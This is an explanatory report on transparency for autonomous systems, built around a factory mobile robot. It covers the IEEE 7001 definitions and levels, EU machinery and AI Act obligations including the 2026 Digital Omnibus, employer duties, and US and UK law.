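# Transparency requirements for autonomous systems, and the limits of testing transparency where safety is at stake

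## What transparency means for an autonomous system, and who needs it

Transparency, for an autonomous system, means that people can find out what the system is doing and why. An autonomous system is one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human intervention. Examples include factory robots, driverless vehicles, and software such as medical diagnosis programs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence in which transparency is the most frequent principle, present in 73 of 84 sets. Most of these guidelines define it vaguely, and their definitions differ. Anyone who builds, buys or inspects a particular machine needs a more precise definition. The main attempt to provide one is IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from IEEE, the international engineering association, based on the principle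 that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

### A mobile robot in six states

An invented but ordinary example is a mobile robot in a factory, with a wheeled base and an arm on top. It shares the aisles with workers on foot and carries parts between cells, the work areas where people or fixed machines each carry out one step of production. Its own software usually steers it, but occasionally a person in a control room uses a camera to drive it around an obstacle. At any moment the robot is in one of six states.

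| State | What is happening | What can set the robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Its software plans the route and moves base and arm | Nothing further; it moves when the software decides |
| Remotely driven | A person in the control room steers it | A command from the remote driver |
| Waiting but energised | It stands at a cell with power on its motors | A signal from the cell, without warning from any person |
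| Protective stop | A safety function has halted it, for instance because someone came close; the motors may still have power | The person moves away, and the robot resumes |
| Emergency stop | Someone has pressed a stop button, and the motors have no power | Someone releases the button and then restarts the robot |
| Fault | It has halted after detecting a failure in itself, such as a dead sensor | A technician clears the fault and restarts it |

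In four of the six states the robot stands still. A worker who comes round a corner and finds it motionless cannot tell from that alone whether it will move in a second, move once the worker steps back, or stay still until somebody restarts it. The worker does not know the system state, which is the machine's present condition, including its mode, whether it is energised, and what it is about to do.

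Safety engineers already treat these kinds of standstill separately. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), distinguishes stops by whether the energy stays on. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators, the parts that produce movement. Where the work requires a stop with the energy left on, the machine must monitor and maintain that stop, although it looks the same from the aisle as a stop with the energy cut.

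### The definition in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Winfield and colleagues give this wording from the draft standard, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the same opening words from the published version.

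The mention of designers widens the definition beyond lamps and screens, so a record of development decisions or an interactive manual can count too. "Honest" rules out false information and also information that is accurate but deceptive. Suppose a green lamp on the robot glows whenever there is no fault. The lamp is accurate, but workers may take green to mean that they can safely walk past, and a designer who knows this could hardly call the lamp honest.

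The message "stopped because the scanner has detected a person" gives a cause that "stopped" alone leaves out, so a worker can infer what will end the stop. Whether a message is meaningful depends on who reads it. A four-digit fault code may be exactly what a maintenance technician wants but useless to anybody else in the aisle.

These demands can conflict. The drafters discussed whether a plain log was enough or whether the system had to provide an explanation. Some doubted that explanations were desirable at all, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error. For example, "Waiting for a person to move" is easier to understand than a table of distance readings, but if the software has mistaken a hanging cable for a person, the explanation is wrong even though the readings are correct.

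The IEEE definition covers the causes of a system's behaviour but not what the system will do next, which other writers treat as close to central. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) reviewed research on humans and robots that share control, and found that one of the most common meanings of transparency is an understanding of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. It also calls transparency a "suitcase" word, meaning one that holds several meanings. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) warns that the lack of an agreed definition may make it harder to apply rules that require transparency. For a person within reach of a robot arm, knowing its next movement surely matters most, so a specification that copies the IEEE wording should explicitly add what the system will do next.

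Explainability is a narrower term than transparency, and it has two meanings. In IEEE 7001, it is the extent to which people who are not experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, uses "explainability" for information about the reasoning behind a past action or recommendation, and "display transparency" for a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. The committee thinks that in fast, time-constrained work people will decide mainly on the real-time display, while explanations will improve the understanding of the system that they bring to the next occasion. An employer who writes "the robot shall be explainable" into a purchase contract could therefore receive a plain-language status panel, which fits the first meaning, or a report generated after the shift, which fits the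 second.

### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing into" a machine from "seeing through" it. Users see into a machine when it shows them what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. They see through it when they stop noticing it, as they would a clean window.

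Teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance, is the usual example of transparency in the sense of seeing through the machine. With little delay, good feedback and an immersive display, the operator perceives and handles the remote surroundings as if no machine were in between. Alonso and de la Puente describe ideal transparency as a remote robot following the operator's controls exactly, and note that communication delays degrade it.

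The remote driver of the factory robot needs both kinds of transparency. To steer past a pallet, the driver wants to look through the robot at the aisle. If a worker then steps out and the robot goes into a protective stop, the controls no longer respond, and the driver has to see into the machine to learn that a safety function has intervened and that the link has not failed. An interface that hides the machine well during driving can make the stop more confusing. The worker gains nothing from the driver's clear view and may not even know there is a driver. A requirement for a "transparent interface" on a remotely driven machine has to specify which kind of transparency is needed, and for whom.

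### Transparency of control

The worker's problem calls for a term of its own. Transparency of control is how well people can tell who or what is directing a machine, in which mode, and how to stop it or take over. It comes down to four questions that a person near the machine, or in charge of it, should be able to answer:

- Who or what is directing the machine now?
- In which mode is it?
- What will it do next?
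- How can I stop it or take over?

In a well-built machine, the control system determines who is directing the machine and which mode it is in. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, where there are several control positions, using one must exclude using the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. The selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. Makers must also fit the indicators needed for safe operation, and the operator must be able to read them from the control position. A worker in the aisle, away from that position, cannot tell from a robot's wheels who is in charge, because they turn the same way whether software or a distant driver commands them.

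Anyone beside the robot can press its emergency stop, but taking over requires the right controls and some training. Pressing the button does not give that person control, and under the regulation, releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. A bystander, someone near the machine with no role in running it, needs to know how to stop it and where to stand. An operator, someone who runs, supervises or intervenes in it, also needs to know how to take over.

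### Who needs which information

Early in 2017, during work on the IEEE 7001 standard, the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that transparency "is not one thing". An elderly person does not need to understand a care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. Winfield listed five groups: users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. IEEE 7001 kept these groups, adding bystanders to the wider society group. The standard grades transparency separately for each group, on a scale from 0 to 5.

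Suppose the factory robot comes out of a protective stop and its arm strikes a worker on the shoulder. The operator, a user under IEEE 7001, needed to know beforehand what the robot was doing and why. Winfield and colleagues say that transparency to users both builds and calibrates their confidence in a system. Calibration guards against over-trust, which is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants.

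The injured worker was a bystander, who needed less information but needed it within a second or two: that the machine was live and would move when the worker stepped away. The standard groups bystanders with the general public, which fits a factory poorly. Its requirements for this group start from the rule that people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and that the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction. They go on to warnings and to information about the data the system collects. Workers in the aisle already recognize a wheeled robot as a robot, so a specification that meets only the public's most basic needs can leave out the one fact that would have kept the worker clear of the arm.

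A certifier, who judges whether the robot is safe enough to use, should have seen evidence long before the accident. This evidence should include at least a technical specification and documents showing how the maker verified that the system was built correctly and validated that it was the right system for the job. For a stricter assessment, the certifier may also need the source code and, if the robot learns, details of where its training data came from.

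After an incident, the investigator has to reconstruct what happened from records of sensor readings, human commands and the robot's decisions. Records of outward events alone don't fully explain a failure. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. A lawyer or expert witness relies on the investigator's findings and must be able to interpret them. They may also ask how the maker ran its business, for instance whether it had a certified quality management system or had carried out an ethical risk assessment.

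A system can be transparent to one group without being transparent to another. The factory robot could have a data recorder that is very useful to the investigator and still give the worker beside it no sign that it is about to move.

### Where information stands in machine safety

The vocabulary of machine safety is older than the debate about transparency. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The scanner and control circuit that halt the factory robot when someone comes close perform a safety function. This halt is a protective stop, which is automatic and need not remove power from the motors.

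Designers reduce risk in a set order. They first make the machine safe, so that the hazard is absent or small. They then add guards, such as fences, and protective devices, such as the scanner, for the hazards that remain. Information and warnings come last and address any remaining risk. The regulation applies the first two steps to moving parts, which makers must design to prevent dangerous contact and, where risks persist, fit with guards or protective devices. It also requires makers to rule out assembly errors by design or, failing this, to put information on the parts. Emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and cannot replace them.

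For the factory robot, safe design might mean an arm that folds away during travel and moves slowly near people. The scanner comes second, and the lamps, sounds, floor markings and training come third. They are in this order because a slow arm and a working scanner protect a worker who is tired, looking at a phone or on their first day, whereas a lamp protects only someone who notices it, understands it and acts in time.

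Most of what a bystander or operator learns from the machine during work belongs to the last step, so a better display does not justify leaving out the scanner. The information that goes to a certifier instead lets an outsider check whether the earlier steps were done properly. The boundary can also shift if workers come to rely on a lamp to decide when to enter the robot's path. A failure of the lamp then raises their risk, so under the definition's wording it begins to look like part of a safety function. Its designer would then have to consider how it can fail as well as how easily people can see it.

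### Situation awareness

Research on situation awareness examines whether a person notices, understands and acts in time. The National Academies set out three levels in the usual definition, which Mica Endsley gave in 1988. Level 1 is perception of the elements in the surroundings, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, describes this framework as dominant in fields from aviation to human–robot interaction.

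A worker who meets the robot in a protective stop reaches level 1 by seeing its amber lamp. At level 2, the worker understands that amber means the robot has halted with its motors still live. At level 3, the worker predicts that the robot will start moving again once the path is clear, and so steps back out of the arm's reach rather than across the robot's front. The worker can fail at any of these levels even if the lamp works perfectly.

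People often miss a signal altogether, although designers tend to worry about whether people will understand it. According to *Cognitive States Matter* (2020), failures of perception made up about 76% of situation awareness errors in aviation. The figure comes from older work by Jones and Endsley on trained cockpit crews, so it can't be assumed to hold in a factory aisle. But the same causes apply there: distraction, high workload, narrowed attention, and information that was never clearly presented.

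Situation awareness is something a person has, while transparency in the IEEE sense is a transfer of information that an assessor can check by examining the machine and its documents. The National Academies stress that the team member who needs a piece of information must have it, and that it is not enough for others on the team to know it. For example, the remote driver in the control room may know that the robot will resume in three seconds, but the worker whose shoulder is next to the arm needs to know it.

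## What the law requires of makers, employers and operators

Two bodies of European law affect whether a worker beside a robot arm knows what it is about to do. Product law binds the maker and sets conditions the robot must meet before anyone uses it. Workplace law binds the employer that deploys the robot and gives a few duties to the people who work with it. A buyer or inspector needs to know both, because most product rules on communication concern operators, and a worker beside the robot is usually not an operator.

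### Finding the product law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Machines placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale, so two factories could receive the same model of robot a few weeks apart under different requirements. To see which law applies, the buyer can check which one is named in the declaration of conformity, the document in which the maker takes responsibility for meeting the requirements.

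A company can be the legal maker of a machine even if its name is not on the nameplate. According to the recitals of the EU regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use has all of a maker's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it makes a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the original maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for significant new protective measures. If the employer fits the factory robot with a longer gripper that reaches beyond the scanner's field, and then wires a second scanner into the safety controls, the employer has probably become the maker. An integrator, a company that links the robot and the cells so that they work as one machine, can be the maker of the whole.

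The next step is to find out whether an outside body must check the robot. Makers of most machines can assess conformity themselves, unless the machine has embedded systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A notified body, an organisation authorised to assess conformity, must examine those systems. If an ordinary laser scanner with its own conformity papers stops the factory robot, the maker can assess the rest of the robot alone. The maker needs a notified body if it builds in a camera system that learns to recognise people and the robot relies on that system to stop.

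The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term plainly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that the maker trains once and then freezes. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European agricultural machinery makers, listed among the next steps an application guide to avoid diverging interpretations. A maker with a frozen network would be wise to get a notified body's view early, since whether the network counts as self-evolving also determines which rules on artificial intelligence apply.

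### Telling operators what the robot will do

Section 1.1.6 of the regulation's Annex III is the closest European machinery law comes to a transparency requirement. Where relevant, the maker must adapt the machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". The machine must also respond to people adequately and appropriately, for instance through words or gestures. The clause therefore covers the reason for an action and also the next action itself, which the IEEE 7001 definition leaves out.

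The clause applies only to machines whose behaviour or logic is meant to be at least partly self-evolving, and which can work with varying levels of autonomy. If the factory robot's route planner learns from each shift which aisles are busy, the clause covers the robot. If the planner follows fixed rules, the maker can argue that the clause does not apply, however autonomous the robot may seem to the people around it.

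The clause is also one of several ergonomic principles that the maker must take into account when reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, likewise describes the change as an extension of the ergonomics requirements. The sections on controls and warnings give an inspector a firmer basis for showing that a poor display is dangerous and not just tiring.

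Evolis' *Draft table for comments* records an earlier Dutch proposal that would have gone further, requiring machines equipped with machine learning to indicate which actions they are about to perform and to give details of the information behind those actions. Denmark replied that the existing directive already covered such machines. The adopted text requires only a reason. If the robot mistakes a hanging cable for a person, "waiting for a person to move" gives the operator a reason, but the Dutch wording might have required the robot to show the sensor reading that produced the mistake.

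The maker has to choose how to measure "comprehensible" and defend that measure in the technical documentation, because the regulation does not specify one. For lifting machinery, the same annex sets a test load, generally 1.25 times the maximum working load for powered machines, but it sets no figure for the share of operators who must understand a message, or how quickly.

More general requirements apply whether or not the machine learns. The information needed to control it must be unambiguous and easily understood, and must not overload the operator. Each position of a mode selector must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The maker may replace the selector with another method, such as a login, that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. On mobile machinery, nobody should be able to disable a warning device by accident, and if the device is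 essential for safety, its failure must be apparent to the operator. If the factory robot's amber lamp is essential for safety, for example, the operator must be able to tell when it has burnt out.

### The supervisor and the remote driver

The Machinery Regulation has separate rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which apply whether or not the machine learns. A machine qualifies if it has a mode in which it carries out all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area without an operator's permanent interaction. The factory robot qualifies in its automatic state.

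Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

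The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They may do so only when they can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The robot's control system must keep performing the safety functions by itself whatever the supervisor orders, so a supervisor who is sure that the aisle is empty cannot order the robot to ignore its scanner.

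Someone who steers the robot around a pallet by camera goes beyond these powers and is a driver, a term the regulation extends to people who guide a machine by remote control. A driver needs enough visibility to operate the machine safely, and the control unit must clearly identify which machine it controls. The robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

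In the example factory, one person in the control room may be both supervisor and driver, with different powers in each role. The regulation does not specify how the screen should show the change of role, but the rules on mode selection, indicators and unambiguous information together suggest that the screen should show it clearly. Otherwise the person may try to steer the machine when they can only stop it, or assume that the software is steering when it is waiting for them.

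### What the worker on foot receives

The Machinery Regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so the robot's cleaner counts as one. A person wholly or partly in a danger zone is an "exposed person". The worker who walks past the robot is an exposed person but not an operator, so the duty to communicate planned actions does not extend to them.

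The regulation relies mainly on the machine stopping to protect this worker. Autonomous mobile machinery must run in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and other obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. In a shared aisle, the machine needs the detection devices. In automatic mode, a machine may restart on its own after a stoppage, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must also prevent moving parts from starting while the operator can reach them.

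Under a general rule on starting, a sound or light must warn people before a machine starts if the operator cannot check that the danger zones are empty and the control system does not prevent a start while someone is in them. People must then have time to leave or to prevent the start. For mobile machinery, a later section limits this warning to reversing. Remotely controlled machines that could hit or crush people must signal their movements or have some means of protecting people from that risk, and a scanner could be enough.

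The maker must still warn of any risks that remain, and an unsupervised machine must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people. But a robot with a reliable scanner, a fault alarm and a warning sign could apparently comply without showing the worker that it is about to resume after a protective stop. This fits the order of priority in machine safety, which puts information after other protective measures. A buyer who wants such a signal should therefore write it into the contract.

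### Instructions and the robot standards

The maker's instructions to the employer must describe the intended use, known misuses, remaining risks, protective measures for the user to take, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. They must also cover any training operators need. For autonomous mobile machinery, they must specify the characteristics of the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. The employer needs these details to mark the floor and decide where people may walk.

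Makers may supply the instructions digitally, but users must be able to download and print them so that they are available during a breakdown. The instructions must stay online for the machine's expected lifetime or ten years, whichever is longer. A buyer who asks for a paper copy at the time of purchase must receive it free within a month. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, which matters if a brochure calls the robot "safe around people" and the manual lists places where it is not.

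The standard ISO 10218 gives engineers more detail. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and part 2 is for the integrator who builds the robot into an application or cell. Part 1 has long required the maker to indicate the status of the controls, for instance power on, fault detected or automatic operation, and to make the selected mode unambiguous. Selecting a mode must not by itself start the robot. The integrator must assess the finished application and supply information for its use, because the maker of the arm cannot know what the gripper will hold or where people will stand. For the wheeled base, engineers usually turn to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

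A robot that follows a standard is presumed to meet the law only if the European Union has published a reference to it in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, one that European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request. An ISO standard does not qualify by itself. CEMA noted that each existing standard would need at least a new annex linking its clauses to the regulation. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a maker who cites ISO 10218 for mode selection still has to show separately how the robot communicates its planned actions.

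### How the AI Act's duties moved into machinery law

Until 2026, a robot with a learning safety system was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. In the example, a learning camera system that stops the robot would qualify.

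Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Almost none of them apply to products under the laws in Section B, so product law has to supply the substantive requirements instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

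The Omnibus requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under a power given to it by Parliament and the Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes the two articles that bear most on transparency, Articles 13 and 14. They must also reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting of serious incidents).

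| Date | What applies to the factory robot |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer cover machinery directly |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for certain uses of AI, including some software that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts on high-risk AI in machinery must apply by now |

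The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A panel that explains the robot's route to the operator is probably user assistance. But if workers use it to decide when to cross the robot's path, its failure could endanger them, and the maker would have to reconsider the classification.

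### The content of Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 of the AI Act covers the information given to deployers, the organisations that use a system. In the factory, the deployer is the employer. The maker must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output.

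For a camera that recognises people, the employer would learn how accurately the system detects them and, for example, whether it does worse when someone is crouching behind a trolley. The Machinery Regulation already requires instructions to list remaining risks, but does not expressly require them to give a measured accuracy.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. The maker must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

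- understand its capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Much of this overlaps with the supervisory function. The attention to over-trust is new, and a rule on it would give an inspector grounds to ask how the interface discourages over-trust. But the power to disregard an output is poorly suited to a safety function. If the output is "person ahead", a supervisor who overrides it could send the arm into someone, and the Machinery Regulation already requires the robot to perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. The delegated acts will have to separate outputs that people may overrule freely from those they may overrule only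 to make the robot more cautious.

Neither article gives the worker in the aisle anything directly. Article 13 informs the employer, and Article 14 equips whoever oversees the system.

### What applies until the delegated acts

From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, the maker must follow the existing text of Annex III. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, stresses that these requirements apply in full even though no harmonised standards under the regulation yet deal with AI. The duties to assess risks, communicate planned actions and provide a supervisory function therefore apply before 2028. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour changes in ways its maker intends.

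The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A maker could therefore use Articles 13 and 14 now as a checklist for a learning safety system. The articles are not binding on the robot, but their substance is due to become binding during its working life, and a redesigned model placed on the market after August 2028 will have to comply with it.

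Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that complies with harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI, until equivalent standards or specifications exist under that Regulation. The relevant texts on transparency and human oversight are prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Both are drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates, so they create no presumption of conformity. A maker can use them to plan a design but should not cite them as proof of compliance.

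### The dispute over the 2026 change

The argument for the change is that a maker of a robot with a learning camera would otherwise have had to satisfy two laws about the same risk. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union cites possible overlaps, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. According to EUROGIP, a maker will in principle not need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, so a second assessment could be a heavy burden for them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, concludes that the protection remains but has been relocated.

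Trade unions dispute this. In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter to the Parliament's negotiator, industriAll Europe objected to the direction of the talks on behalf of seven million workers. After the deal, it called the result a "major regulatory gap" and predicted a weaker and more fragmented safety framework. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that strict requirements for AI are necessary, not an administrative burden, because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did.

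The European Trade Union Confederation also denied that the move was needed. In a statement reposted by the Estonian union body EAKL, *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), it pointed out that the AI Act already has mechanisms to prevent duplication. The Omnibus's own recitals support this, listing three articles that let makers fold AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. The Omnibus also gives the Commission a new power to limit particular AI Act duties where a Section A law protects people equally well. Legislators could have left machinery in Section A and relied on that power.

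The complaint about a gap before August 2028 is weaker, because the AI Act's high-risk duties for products that remain in Section A also start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Until then, workers near a robot lack the protection of those duties whichever section machinery is in. The rules are not obviously fragmented either, since the Machinery Regulation applies directly in every member state.

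The greater danger comes after that date, when Section A products will fall under the AI Act's duties automatically but machinery will depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time and writing them well. EUROGIP, which does not oppose the change, also says its effectiveness will depend on the precise content of those acts.

*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, raises a separate objection, that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in machines can also affect work pace, task allocation and monitoring. The objection has some force, because the Omnibus tells the Commission to add "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. But the AI Act still covers some of these uses. Software that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or monitors their performance, is high-risk in its own right, and the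 duties for it begin on 2 December 2027. If the robot's fleet software in the example factory does either, moving machinery to Section B does not exempt it.

### What falls on the employer

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use them according to their instructions, monitor them, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system at the workplace.

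The Omnibus requires the delegated acts to reflect Section 2 of the chapter and four other articles, but not Article 26, which is in Section 3. Article 26 also no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. A reason for leaving it off the list is that the Machinery Regulation governs how makers design and supply machines and leaves rules on their use largely to member states. Even so, the employer using the factory robot no longer has a specific duty to tell workers about a learning safety system.

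The AI Act requires employers to take measures to support AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to deal with AI systems. The change has the odd side effect that this duty no longer covers the high-risk camera system that keeps the arm away from people, though it still covers an AI route planner that is not high-risk.

Many of employers' duties come from general workplace law. The EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, requires employers to assess risks, inform and train workers, and consult them or their representatives when planning new technologies that affect safety and health. It applies whether or not the technology uses AI. Directive 2009/104/EC, on the use of work equipment, more specifically requires employers to give workers adequate and comprehensible information about the equipment, including foreseeable abnormal situations, and to train those who use it.

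The work equipment directive also requires employers to make workers aware of dangers from equipment in their immediate work area, even if they do not use it themselves. Where equipment moves around, employers must set traffic rules. They must also organise the work to keep people on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates. If people have to be there, employers must take measures to prevent injury.

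In the example factory, the employer must therefore explain the robot's amber lamp. This duty extends to temporary staff and people who only cross the aisle to reach the canteen. The employer can draw on the maker's instructions, but keeping the manual in the control room does not inform anyone in the aisle. An inspector could reasonably ask a few passing workers what the lamp means, as well as checking the training register.

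Workplace law has no exact equivalent of Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support. A control-room operator may know how to stop the robot and still hesitate because a stoppage holds up the line. Member states could add such a requirement. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act still lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and allows collective agreements that do so. Meanwhile, an employer can write the authority to stop the robot into the operator's job description.

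Operators and other workers also have duties under the framework directive. They must use machinery correctly, in line with their training and instructions, must not disconnect or alter safety devices arbitrarily, and must report serious and immediate dangers. These duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. If an operator misreads the robot's mode because nobody explained the display, the employer cannot use the operator's duty of care as a defence.

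### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the law puts most of the burden on the employer. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, federal law has no general requirement that makers show an industrial robot's conformity before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on an employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and on rules such as those for machine guarding and for controlling hazardous energy. The energy rules require employers to instruct technicians and other workers in the area about the shutdown procedure and the ban on restarting a locked-out machine. But these rules cover servicing and maintenance, so they help little when a robot pauses during normal production. A voluntary American standard, R15.06, adopts the content of ISO 10218.

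British employers have duties close to those in the EU because both grew from the same directives. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require information, instructions and training for people who use equipment. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to give all employees, including those on foot, comprehensible information about the risks identified in the risk assessment. For makers, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 implemented the EU's 2006 directive, which had no clause on communicating planned actions. A company that runs the same robot in Germany, Ohio and Wales could apply the strictest version of each duty at all three sites, which would also give workers who move between them the same signals.

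## Specifying transparency with the IEEE 7001 standard

European machinery law does not specify how well operators must understand a robot, so an employer who wants more than the legal minimum has to write the requirement into the purchase contract. IEEE 7001 helps with the wording because its levels describe what a maker must provide for each of the five stakeholder groups.

The standard covers all autonomous systems, from care robots to credit-scoring software. According to IEEE, it includes safety-critical systems but does not advise designers on how to make a system transparent. It also does not cover how transparent one system is to another. An employer can use the standard to require that operators can find out why the factory robot left a cell, but not to specify the signal the cell sends to the robot.

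### The draft and the published text

Winfield and colleagues describe the standard as it stood in July 2021. IEEE approved the final text in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and offers the PDF free (IEEE, 2022). A contract should cite the published text, because the wording changed.

One change is that the published standard divides users into non-experts, domain experts and superusers. Non-experts include people who use a system every day, such as someone who loads parts onto the factory robot each morning. A production engineer might count as a domain expert, and a technician with full access to the robot's settings as a superuser.

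The levels for users also changed. In *Mind The Gap*, a study of what designers think of the standard, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) reproduce the wording for non-expert users from an August 2021 draft. They found no significant differences between that draft and the published standard in the parts they studied.

| Level | July 2021, for robots | August 2021, for all systems |
|---|---|---|
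| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity |
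| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The later wording is broader. A short film might now meet level 1 without a manual. At level 4, "a given situation" could mean an imagined situation or the one the robot is in, so an employer who wants answers to hypothetical questions should ask for them explicitly.

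### How the levels work for users

Each level describes a property of the system, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. The drafters intended level 1 to describe what well-designed systems already had or could easily add. Some higher levels depended on research that was still under way in 2021.

At level 1, the factory robot's manual would explain, for instance, that the robot resumes after a protective stop once the person has moved away. At level 2, a new operator could move a figure into the robot's path on a screen and watch the robot stop and start again. At level 3, an operator who sees the robot halt in an empty aisle could ask why and learn that the left scanner had detected an object 80 centimetres away. At level 4, the operator could ask what the robot would do if a trolley blocked the aisle and learn that it would wait 20 seconds and then call for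 a remote driver. At level 5, the robot would explain itself all the time, perhaps in more detail for a new operator than for an experienced one.

For most groups the levels are cumulative, so a system that meets level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. The levels for users are an exception, since a designer may provide the simulation instead of the manual, or both. "Level 3 for users" therefore does not show that a manual exists, so a specification should list every level it requires, for example "1, 2 and 3".

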